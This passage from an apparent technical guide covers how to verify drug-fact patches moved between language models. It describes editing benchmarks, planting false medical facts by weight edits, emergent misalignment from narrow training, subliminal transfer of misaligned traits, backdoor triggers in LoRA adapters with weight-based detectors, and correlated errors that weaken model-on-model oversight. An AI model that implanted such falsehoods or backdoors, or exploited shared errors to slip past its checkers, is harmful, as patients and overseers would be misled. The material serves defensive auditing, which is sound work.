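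The edited models correctly answered at least 86.8% of questions that used another name for the subject, in every setting. They did much worse on questions about the logical consequences of an edit, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, the model got 53.8% of these right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more connected facts that an edit would need to change. ROME also did worse on smaller models.

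Failed edits often left the model with a worse answer than its old one. Of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA 7B after ROME edits, only 20.5% were the old answer. Another 45% were something like "unknown", and 34.5% named a wrong object or were unrelated text. A patched small model may therefore lose a sensible answer about warfarin without gaining a better one.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains. (Zexuan Zhong, the lead author, is not the Zhong who developed Seeking.) Each question, such as who is married to the British prime minister, combines two to four facts. The researchers chose chains in which GPT-J knew every fact, then changed one or more of the facts and asked for the new answer. Each question came in three wordings, and a correct answer to any one of them was enough.

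| GPT-J | New facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chain question answered | Same, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT, the model had all the facts it needed for 91.3% of the chains and could answer only 7.0% of the questions, so missing facts explain little of the failure. The results were starker still for real changes in the world, such as a new head of state. There MEMIT installed every fact, and the model answered 0.3% of the chain questions, compared with 34.3% before editing. (In 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000-question subset they had used, because some of its edits contradicted each other, so older and newer scores on it may not be comparable.)

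The first row of the table shows that GPT-J could answer only about 40% of the chain questions, even with facts it had learned in ordinary training. A small recipient may be no better at drug interactions, so the warfarin question needs its own baseline of similar two-step questions, using drug facts the recipient had learned before the patch. If the recipient also fails those, its failure on the warfarin question is weak evidence against the patch.

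A tester who asks a chain question should also ask about each of its parts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. For the running example, the tester would ask which enzyme fluconazole inhibits, which enzyme breaks down warfarin, and what happens when a patient takes both. If the recipient gets both parts right and the combination wrong, it has the patched fact but can't combine it with the other one.

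A correct answer doesn't prove that the patch worked. If the patched model correctly predicts that a second drug will raise warfarin levels but fails questions about CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, the prediction may be a guess or may come from a warning about the two drugs in its training data. *PokeMQA* (2023) guards against this by counting an answer only if every intermediate step is also correct.

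### Neighbours and general ability

The standard tests of locality, which check whether unrelated knowledge survives an edit, are less informative than they look. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 of the ZsRE questions used in these tests to an unedited Llama 3 8B. Its answers matched the official ones only about 33% of the time. For the other two-thirds, a test against the official answer can't show whether an edit damaged the model's knowledge, because the model didn't have that knowledge.

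Under teacher forcing, the model scored 40.6% on the questions where its answer agreed with the official one and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly separated the two groups. Requiring the exact official wording did not solve this, since the model then scored 0.5% on the first group and 0% on the second.

Another common test passes the model as long as the edit's new answer remains less probable than the old one, so it misses smaller shifts in probability. Suppose the unpatched recipient gives CYP2D6 a probability of 90% and CYP2C9 10% after "terbinafine inhibits", and the patch changes these to 60% and 40%. The model still passes on this neighbour, although the wrong enzyme has become four times as likely.

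Liu and colleagues propose comparing the recipient with itself before and after the edit, without any official answer. One measure is the KL divergence between the old probabilities *p* and the new ones *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For terbinafine, this gives 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. An unchanged recipient would score 0. The value is also positive if the recipient used to be wrong about terbinafine and is now right, so the tester still has to read the answers that changed most to see whether the change did harm.

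A good list of neighbours includes drugs that act like fluconazole, which a pharmacist would pick, and drugs whose hidden states in the recipient are most similar to fluconazole's. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that an edit's side effects mainly follow similarity inside the model, which can differ from similarity in human terms. For example, fluoxetine is an antidepressant, but its name begins with the same letters as fluconazole, so the recipient might represent the two as more similar than a pharmacist would consider them.

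A patch also needs a test of general ability, because checks on neighbouring facts can miss broad damage. Some of Anand's edited models fell to chance on MMLU while their locality scores stayed normal. An audit should include a broad exam, a measure of how well the patched model predicts ordinary text, and a human review of some longer answers.

### Comparing the patch with controls

Controls show how much of a gain comes from the donor's knowledge. Suppose a hospital tests five versions of its recipient on 1,000 drug questions and gets these invented scores:

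| Recipient | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unpatched | 40% |
| With a patch made from a donor whose weights someone has shuffled | 44% |
| With a patch made from a donor trained on contract law | 47% |
| With the drug-interaction patch | 52% |
| Unpatched, with the relevant facts in the prompt | 75% |

The patch appears to add 12 points. A patch of random numbers adds 4, and a patch from the contract-law donor, which has no specialist drug knowledge, adds another 3, perhaps by improving the answer format. If these effects add up, 5 points are left for drug knowledge. The comparison is fair only if all three patches have the same size, use the same mixing ratio or number of training steps, and change the recipient's weights by about the same amount.

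When building the patch involves training, the hospital also needs a control trained on the same examples without a donor, such as an adapter made from the recipient's own weights. Seeking used PiSSA as this control.

Five points is a small difference even with 1,000 questions. If each patched recipient answered its own random set, chance alone could produce a gap larger than about 4.4 points in 5% of comparisons. The test is more sensitive if both answer the same questions and only those where they disagree are counted. With 30 disagreements, for example, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so a 20 to 10 split would be weak evidence of a real difference.

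Supplying the facts as text shows what the recipient could do if it had them. In the example, the text adds 35 points, and the patch achieves only a small part of that gain. Published results show a similar gap. Cohen and colleagues put each new fact into the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On their random facts, LLaMA 7B then averaged 82.5% on questions about the facts' consequences, compared with 48.7% after ROME edits. Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, keeps the new facts in a searchable list, splits a question into steps and checks each step against the list. With GPT-J, it answered 38.9% of the multi-step questions in *MQuAKE*, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT. When the edits for 3,000 questions were made at once, the scores fell to 14.2% and 5.4%.

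The text control can also show that the patch didn't cause a failure. If a recipient can't work out what happens to warfarin even when the prompt states both facts, a better patch won't help. Even GPT-3, a much larger model, got only 33.3% of the logical consequences of recent facts right with the new fact in its prompt, and it often declined to answer.

### What a clean sample proves

Checking all 1,000 facts in every wording may cost too much, so the hospital might test a random sample. If the true error rate is *p*, a sample of *n* questions contains no error with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

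$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of 300 questions has no errors, the bound *p* is 0.99%. (If the 300 come from a fixed list of 1,000, the bound is slightly tighter, at eight errors in the whole list.) A single error in the sample raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Checking 300 of the 900 installed facts would easily expose the patch with 72 false ones. The sample would contain about 24 false facts, and the chance of it containing none is practically zero. With a sample of only 30, that chance would be about 8%. The check works only if the answer key comes from an outside source, because all 300 facts would pass if they were scored against the donor's answers.

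The bound also applies only to the kind of question in the sample. If the model answers 300 direct questions correctly, its error rate on reversed questions is still unknown. If the hospital fixes the errors it finds and then repeats the same 300 questions, a result with no errors is little evidence that the patch is reliable, so each new version of the patch needs a fresh sample.

A few hundred random prompts are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a fault appears on one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it, and you would need about 300,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Random prompts may never contain an unusual phrase that someone has deliberately chosen to trigger a hidden behaviour.

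### Looking inside the recipient

Internal checks can reveal some things that prompts can't. If the patch is a removable adapter, switching it off should restore the old answer. If the recipient still outputs "CYP2C9" with the adapter off, the fact didn't come from the patch. For a ROME edit, the leakage ratio from the section on writing facts lets you screen thousands of drug names quickly, without a test question for each, though it covers only the layer that the edit changed. *ChainEdit* (2025) mentions a related measure, GradSim, that compares the training gradients of two facts to study how far an edit to one carries over to the other.

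Probabilities measure a patch's effect more finely than written answers do. Gu and colleagues compute a likelihood margin, the log probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. If the patched recipient gives CYP2C9 a probability of 60% and its old answer, CYP2D6, 20%, the margin is log 3, or 1.1. A margin that shrinks from one version of the patch to the next would show that the recipient is losing the fact while its written answer is still correct.

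A large margin doesn't prove that the recipient has learned the fact, because the margin applies to one prompt and a different prompt can reverse it. RLEdit's average margin was 8.17, or odds of about 3,500 to 1 if the logarithm is natural, yet the edited model did not keep its preference for the new answer in the multiple-choice test.

The recipient's internals don't show whether a fact is true. The false statement "Fluconazole strongly inhibits CYP2C9" can have as large a margin as the correct version. Comparing the weights before and after the patch can confirm that it changed only the intended matrices, but can't show how those changes affect untested prompts.

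## What an unverified patch can do

A hospital that skips these checks could install false drug facts without noticing. The patch could also damage abilities unrelated to its subject, change how the model behaves in general, or contain something an outsider planted. Researchers have demonstrated most of these harms in single models that they edited or trained further, but there is less evidence from patches between models.

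| Harm | In patches between models | Within one model |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Mostly argued | Shown for edits and training |
| Loss of general ability | Shown for injected and mixed weights | Shown for edits |
| Broad misbehaviour from narrow data | A weak effect between related models | Shown for training and adapters |
| Hidden traits | Shown, but weak when sizes differ | Shown between copies of one model |
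| Deliberate tampering | Argued | Shown for edits and adapters |
| Shared errors in a checker | Argued from the similarity of unpatched models | – |

### False facts

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily someone could deliberately put false medical facts into a model. It used 1,025 false statements, such as the claim that nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, treats high blood sugar. Each edit changed a single feed-forward layer, about 1.1% of the weights. The edits made the false completions much more probable and the correct ones less probable, even when the prompt was paraphrased. Perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general test of language ability would not have exposed the edits.

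Han and colleagues conclude that the false facts became part of the model's internal knowledge, but their evidence for this is weaker. They measured how closely the model's free text resembled the false statement, and that score also rises if the model just keeps repeating the statement. In another test, they edited Llama 3 8B with 1,048 false statements, each tied to a question from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model's answers differed from the original's on only 36.0% of the questions.

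*Believe It or Not* (2025) compared ways of implanting 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Direct weight edits did poorly at producing knowledge that the model could use elsewhere. Training on synthetic documents that treat the false fact as true implanted it more deeply, and the models then acted on all but the most egregious falsehoods when carrying out tasks. Fine-tuning on text, the method best suited to patching in connected knowledge, is therefore also the most likely to embed the donor's errors.

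Attackers can also tamper with the training data. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites Alber and colleagues, who showed that poisoned data can corrupt medical models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also treats further training as a route of attack.

Wu and colleagues' document experiment comes closest to showing this harm passing from one model to another, since it moved made-up facts from press releases written by ChatGPT into Llama-2 7B. But the researchers had supplied the falsehoods. No one has measured how many of a donor's own mistakes survive a transfer by the methods in the earlier sections. The defence is to check every claim against an outside source before installing it, but no experiment has measured how many errors that removes from a real patch.

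### Damage outside the patch

Loss of general ability is the best-documented harm from patches between models. Tan and colleagues injected donor weights into Llama-2 7B, which reduced its MMLU score to chance. Fan and colleagues' mixtures failed when the donor's share was too large.

Weight edits can do the same much faster. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found, for each of the three models it tested, single ROME edits from the CounterFact collection that made the model collapse. It defined collapse as a perplexity above 1,000. At a perplexity of 1,000, a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely ones. Perplexity is quick to compute, so it is a good first check after every edit.

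It is a poor last one, since Han and colleagues' false facts left it unchanged. Standard tests of behaviour can also miss subtler damage. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model's free-form text before and after ROME edits to facts such as the one about Tirana, Albania's capital. The edited model often ignored the prompt and wrote about the politics of Albania, Belarus or the USSR, and it described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. Yes-or-no questions about the model's character showed almost no change.

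A patch about fluconazole could plausibly cause the same kind of drift, with antifungals turning up in answers about other drugs. Reading longer answers is the only check here that would catch it. If the patch has already caused drift, restoring the old weights is safer than trying to repair the new ones.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Training a model on bad answers in one subject can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1.

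The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for it, say for teaching, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers.

Training on bad medical advice can cause misalignment, as training on insecure code can. Betley and colleagues report that other groups found misalignment rates of up to 40% in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health and law, and found that the wrong answers in each area caused misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

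A typical donor makes far fewer mistakes than these datasets contain. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the *Persona Features* experiments also mixed right and wrong answers, and that misalignment appeared only when about 25% of the health advice was wrong. The imagined donor in the previous section got 8% of its claims wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but the threshold comes from one model and from deliberately wrong answers.

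#### Harmless facts that the model doesn't believe

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found the effect with data that does not seem harmful. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. This conflicts with the *Persona Features* result on subtle errors. The two studies used different models and methods of making answers wrong, and it is unclear from either which pattern a drug patch would follow.

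Their second experiment looks more like a patch. They took 12 recent news events whose true outcome the model favoured, and trained a separate copy on a false version of each. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to look for signs that the copy treated each version as true. The more the true version still outscored the false one, the more misaligned the copy was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. A fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern.

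The framing of the training data also affected misalignment. In one version, the answers came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. In the other, they came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the fact was true. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the harm comes from stating what one doesn't believe. Another possible explanation is that, because the model wrote its own training answers, those in the first version may have carried traces of the instruction to deceive, even though the researchers removed the instruction itself.

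If the account given by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues is right, even a true patch could do harm. Suppose the recipient model has strongly encoded the false claim that fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6. Training it to output "CYP2C9" would then contradict what it has encoded, just as training it on a falsehood would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues make this argument but did not test true corrections of false claims. A patch that fills a gap should be safer, because it contradicts nothing the model has already encoded. They also tested only LoRA training, so the result may not apply to methods such as MEMIT.

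Content filters miss almost all false-fact data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, used to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both, however, flagged 76% to 99% of the bad medical and financial advice.

#### Moving the misbehaviour between models

Drake and Eberstadt provide the most direct evidence that misalignment can transfer between models through activations. They took a steering vector for misalignment from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random vectors of the same size. The effect is real but small, and the models were closely related.

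The transfer can also be useful. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used such directions from Gemma and Qwen models to suppress misalignment in models of other families. Neither experiment shows that a patch built from facts would also transfer misbehaviour.

#### What prevents or removes it

Mixing ordinary data into the training set helps limit misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on equal parts ordinary chat and bad medical, financial or sports advice. Five showed negligible misalignment, including both medical models, but the sixth, trained on financial advice, reached 18%. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that dilution can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training data. A drug patch therefore needs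 testing for misalignment on drug questions as well as general ones.

Another method, inoculation prompting, is to request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to adopt it everywhere. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, this lowered misalignment from 4.75% to zero. The method only works if someone knows which training answers are bad, and a hospital that knows this would do better to delete them.

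Interventions on the internal direction are less predictable. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from misalignment while training it on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports preventing misalignment during training, with some loss of capability. After training, three kinds of weight edit failed to remove the misalignment, and suppressing the direction each time the model ran removed only about a third of it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also cites a comparison of training-time methods in which none fully stopped misalignment from spreading while preserving the narrow behaviour.

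*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that different judges or thresholds give substantially different misalignment rates for the same outputs, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. A hospital should therefore use the same judge and threshold to compare its patched and unpatched models, and measure their capability too.

### Traits that cross unseen

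A recipient can pick up a donor's habits from text that never mentions them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this subliminal learning. The researchers told a donor to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. After training on the numbers, a copy of the same model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

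Misalignment transferred in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a GPT-4.1 donor on insecure code, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the sequences it generated. A recipient trained on the filtered sequences still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, ten times the rate of the controls. A recipient trained on the donor's worked solutions to maths problems did so roughly 8% of the time, even though the filter had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

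#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that imitation pulls a recipient towards its donor if both start from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Let the donor take a small training step $\Delta_D$, and let *J* hold the slopes of the model's outputs on some unrelated text with respect to its weights. The donor's outputs on that text then shift by about $J\Delta_D$. If the recipient takes a small step of size η to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, it moves by

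$$\Delta_R=\eta J^\top J\Delta_D,\qquad \Delta_D\cdot\Delta_R=\eta\lVert J\Delta_D\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The second expression can't be negative, so the recipient never moves against the donor's step, whatever the text is about. For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs their dot product with the input. Training on owls raises the donor's first weight by 1, which raises its output on the unrelated input (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. With η = 1, the recipient moves by 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). Without any owl data, its first weight rises by about a third as much as the donor's did.

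The proof doesn't cover a 13B donor and a 7B recipient, because their weights have different shapes and no common starting point. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits did not transfer between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

#### Models of different size

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained many recipients on donors' number sequences and counted those that were more likely than every comparable control to name the donor's favourite animal.

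| Donor and recipient | Recipients above every control | Median rise among those, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia with 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect between sizes is therefore real but much weaker, and the median of 1.9 points covers only the successful runs. The models were also small, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to degrade their language.

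Training on the donor's probabilities made transfer more consistent. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. It transferred from the smallest Pythia model to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred in the other direction. This is mildly good news for patches, which go from large models to small ones. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training objective, almost nothing transferred from the smallest model to the 410-million-parameter one. Much of that transfer was therefore visible in the probabilities, though not in the text.

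Other results disagree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's numbers and found no transfer in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to adapter training, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

Results from number sequences may understate the risk for a patch made of ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. The traits Tang and colleagues studied were preferences for animals, trees and colours. It is still unknown whether misalignment passes from a large donor to a small recipient through clean drug facts.

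Filtering the text is a weak defence, as the number experiments show. Choosing a donor with a different starting point from the recipient's helps more, and most patches between models of different sizes already meet that condition. Tests should cover more than the suspected trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that donors also pass on related traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a more direct check that identifies acquired traits by comparing the recipient's LoRA update with directions for individual words. This check doesn't need the training data.

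### Deliberate tampering

Anyone can upload an adapter or an edited model to a public repository, and it may behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. A hospital that downloads a drug-interaction adapter for its large model and converts it for the small one has to trust both the adapter and the conversion. Conversion can discard most of an adapter, as Cross-LoRA's projection may do, but the hospital can't count on it to remove the hidden behavior.

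Random prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so several groups look for tampering in the weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reason that a hidden trigger is a simple link between an input and a behavior, so it concentrates an adapter's magnitude in a few SVD components. Their detector measures this concentration and other statistics in the attention weights of one layer. For each of three model families, they calibrated it on 500 adapters and tested it on 100 new ones, half of them tampered with. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

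A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%, by the formula from the previous section. In a collection of 1,000 adapters with one bad one, that could mean 58 false alarms. The detector's design also assumes that the attacker isn't trying to evade it. And it might flag a legitimate patch, because a rank-one change that installs a single drug fact has all its size in one component. The clean adapters in the tests came from ordinary training on public datasets, so the detector would need recalibration for patches made from a donor's weights.

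Two other studies support this. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used simple measures of size to separate clean from tampered adapters perfectly in one 1.5-billion-parameter model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fixed its detection rule before applying it to new designs. The rule ranked the true trigger first in all fourteen runs with ordinary backdoors.

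#### Finding and reversing edits

An edited model is harder to inspect than an adapter, because the change is already part of the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, show that the edit can still leave a trace. To find the new object of an edited fact, they proceed as follows:

1. Make 600 edits to a model, each in a fresh copy, and keep the edited matrices.
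2. Put one edited matrix into the model and feed the model a fixed, meaningless input.
3. Train the other weights in that layer until the model outputs the object of that edit. Repeat with the other matrices.
4. Insert a suspicious matrix and read the output.

For the running example, the output would be "CYP2C9", without anyone having to ask about fluconazole.

The reversal method needs no training. A ROME edit has to be strong to change the answer, so it tends to show up among the largest SVD components of the edited matrix. Removing up to 15 of those components often restores the original answer.

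| Model with a ROME edit | New object identified | Old answer restored | New answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.40% | 94.52% | 1.29% |
| GPT-J | 97.60% | 80.00% | 2.26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.47% | 80.00% | 6.45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.20% | 62.90% | 26.13% |

The last two columns are somewhat optimistic because they use the number of removed pieces that worked best for each model on these same edits. Reversal works less well on the newer models, and it fails to remove the false answer for a quarter of the edits to Qwen. Most of these tests used one edit per model, while a patch may contain hundreds.

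*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME edits can be reversed because ROME leaves the original fact in the model and suppresses it by drawing too much attention to the edited subject. Switching off one small set of weights, chosen using a few edits, restored the original answers for other edits too. Reversibility is a weakness when an edit corrects a dangerous answer, because that answer remains in the model.

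### When the small model checks the large one

Some hospitals might use the small model to check the large one. A patch undermines that use because it teaches the small model the large model's answers. In the previous section's example, the small model could contradict the large one on 16 of the large model's 80 false claims before the patch, but on only about two afterwards. Because the two models agree more often after the patch, the check appears to go better even though it catches fewer errors.

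No experiment here measured this effect in a patch. The evidence concerns models that are similar for other reasons, as in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They begin with error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with what chance would produce:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

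Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually match in this way on 94%, *k* is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, refines *k* by using the models' probabilities and counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In one study, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The study also found that models' mistakes become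 more alike as the models improve.

A checker from another company can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard's questions, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Sharing a provider or a design made this more likely, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

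A common origin can still make models' errors more correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A patch gives two models a common source of facts, so it could plausibly raise the correlation between their errors in the patched domain.

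Voting among models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one was right. The FDA's table would be a better check on a donor's drug facts than a panel of other models.

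The practical defence is to keep the checker unpatched, or to patch it only with facts from an outside source, and to measure error consistency on questions with known answers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives a rough idea of the benefit by replacing a judge's verdicts with those of other combinations of models. The combination with the lowest error consistency with the judge, 0.34, gained 10.0 points, and the one with the highest, 0.65, gained 3.0. Using a model from another family did not reduce the shared errors. These results are suggestive at best, because they cover only six combinations and two judges.

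### Records, staged release and removal

Some defences apply whatever the harm. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine where models and training data come from, because behaviour alone may not reveal a hidden trait. A patch's record should include the donor and its base model, the prompts and training text, the source used to confirm each fact, and the exact patch file. A digital fingerprint of the file can prove that it hasn't changed since it was recorded, but not that it was sound then. Nobody has measured how much harm such records prevent.

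Staged release limits how many people a bad patch can reach. A hospital could start with one ward, run the old model alongside the patched one, and have a pharmacist review every case where their answers differ. A trial needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of showing a serious error that affects one query in 1,000, by the formula from the previous section. None of the studies above tested staged release on a patch.

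Keeping the patch separate from the recipient's weights is the most dependable defence, because switching off a LoRA adapter or a SkillPack restores the original model exactly. Averaging and editing change the weights themselves, so anyone who uses those methods should keep an untouched copy of the recipient. Youssef and colleagues' method for reversing edits without the original weights recovered the old answer for 63% to 95% of edits.

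Removing the patch does not change models that have already trained on the patched model's output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed traits along chains of models, each trained on text from the one before. When the first recipient picked up a trait, it faded only slowly down the chain. If the hospital used its patched model to write training text for another model, it would need its records to find and retrain that model.
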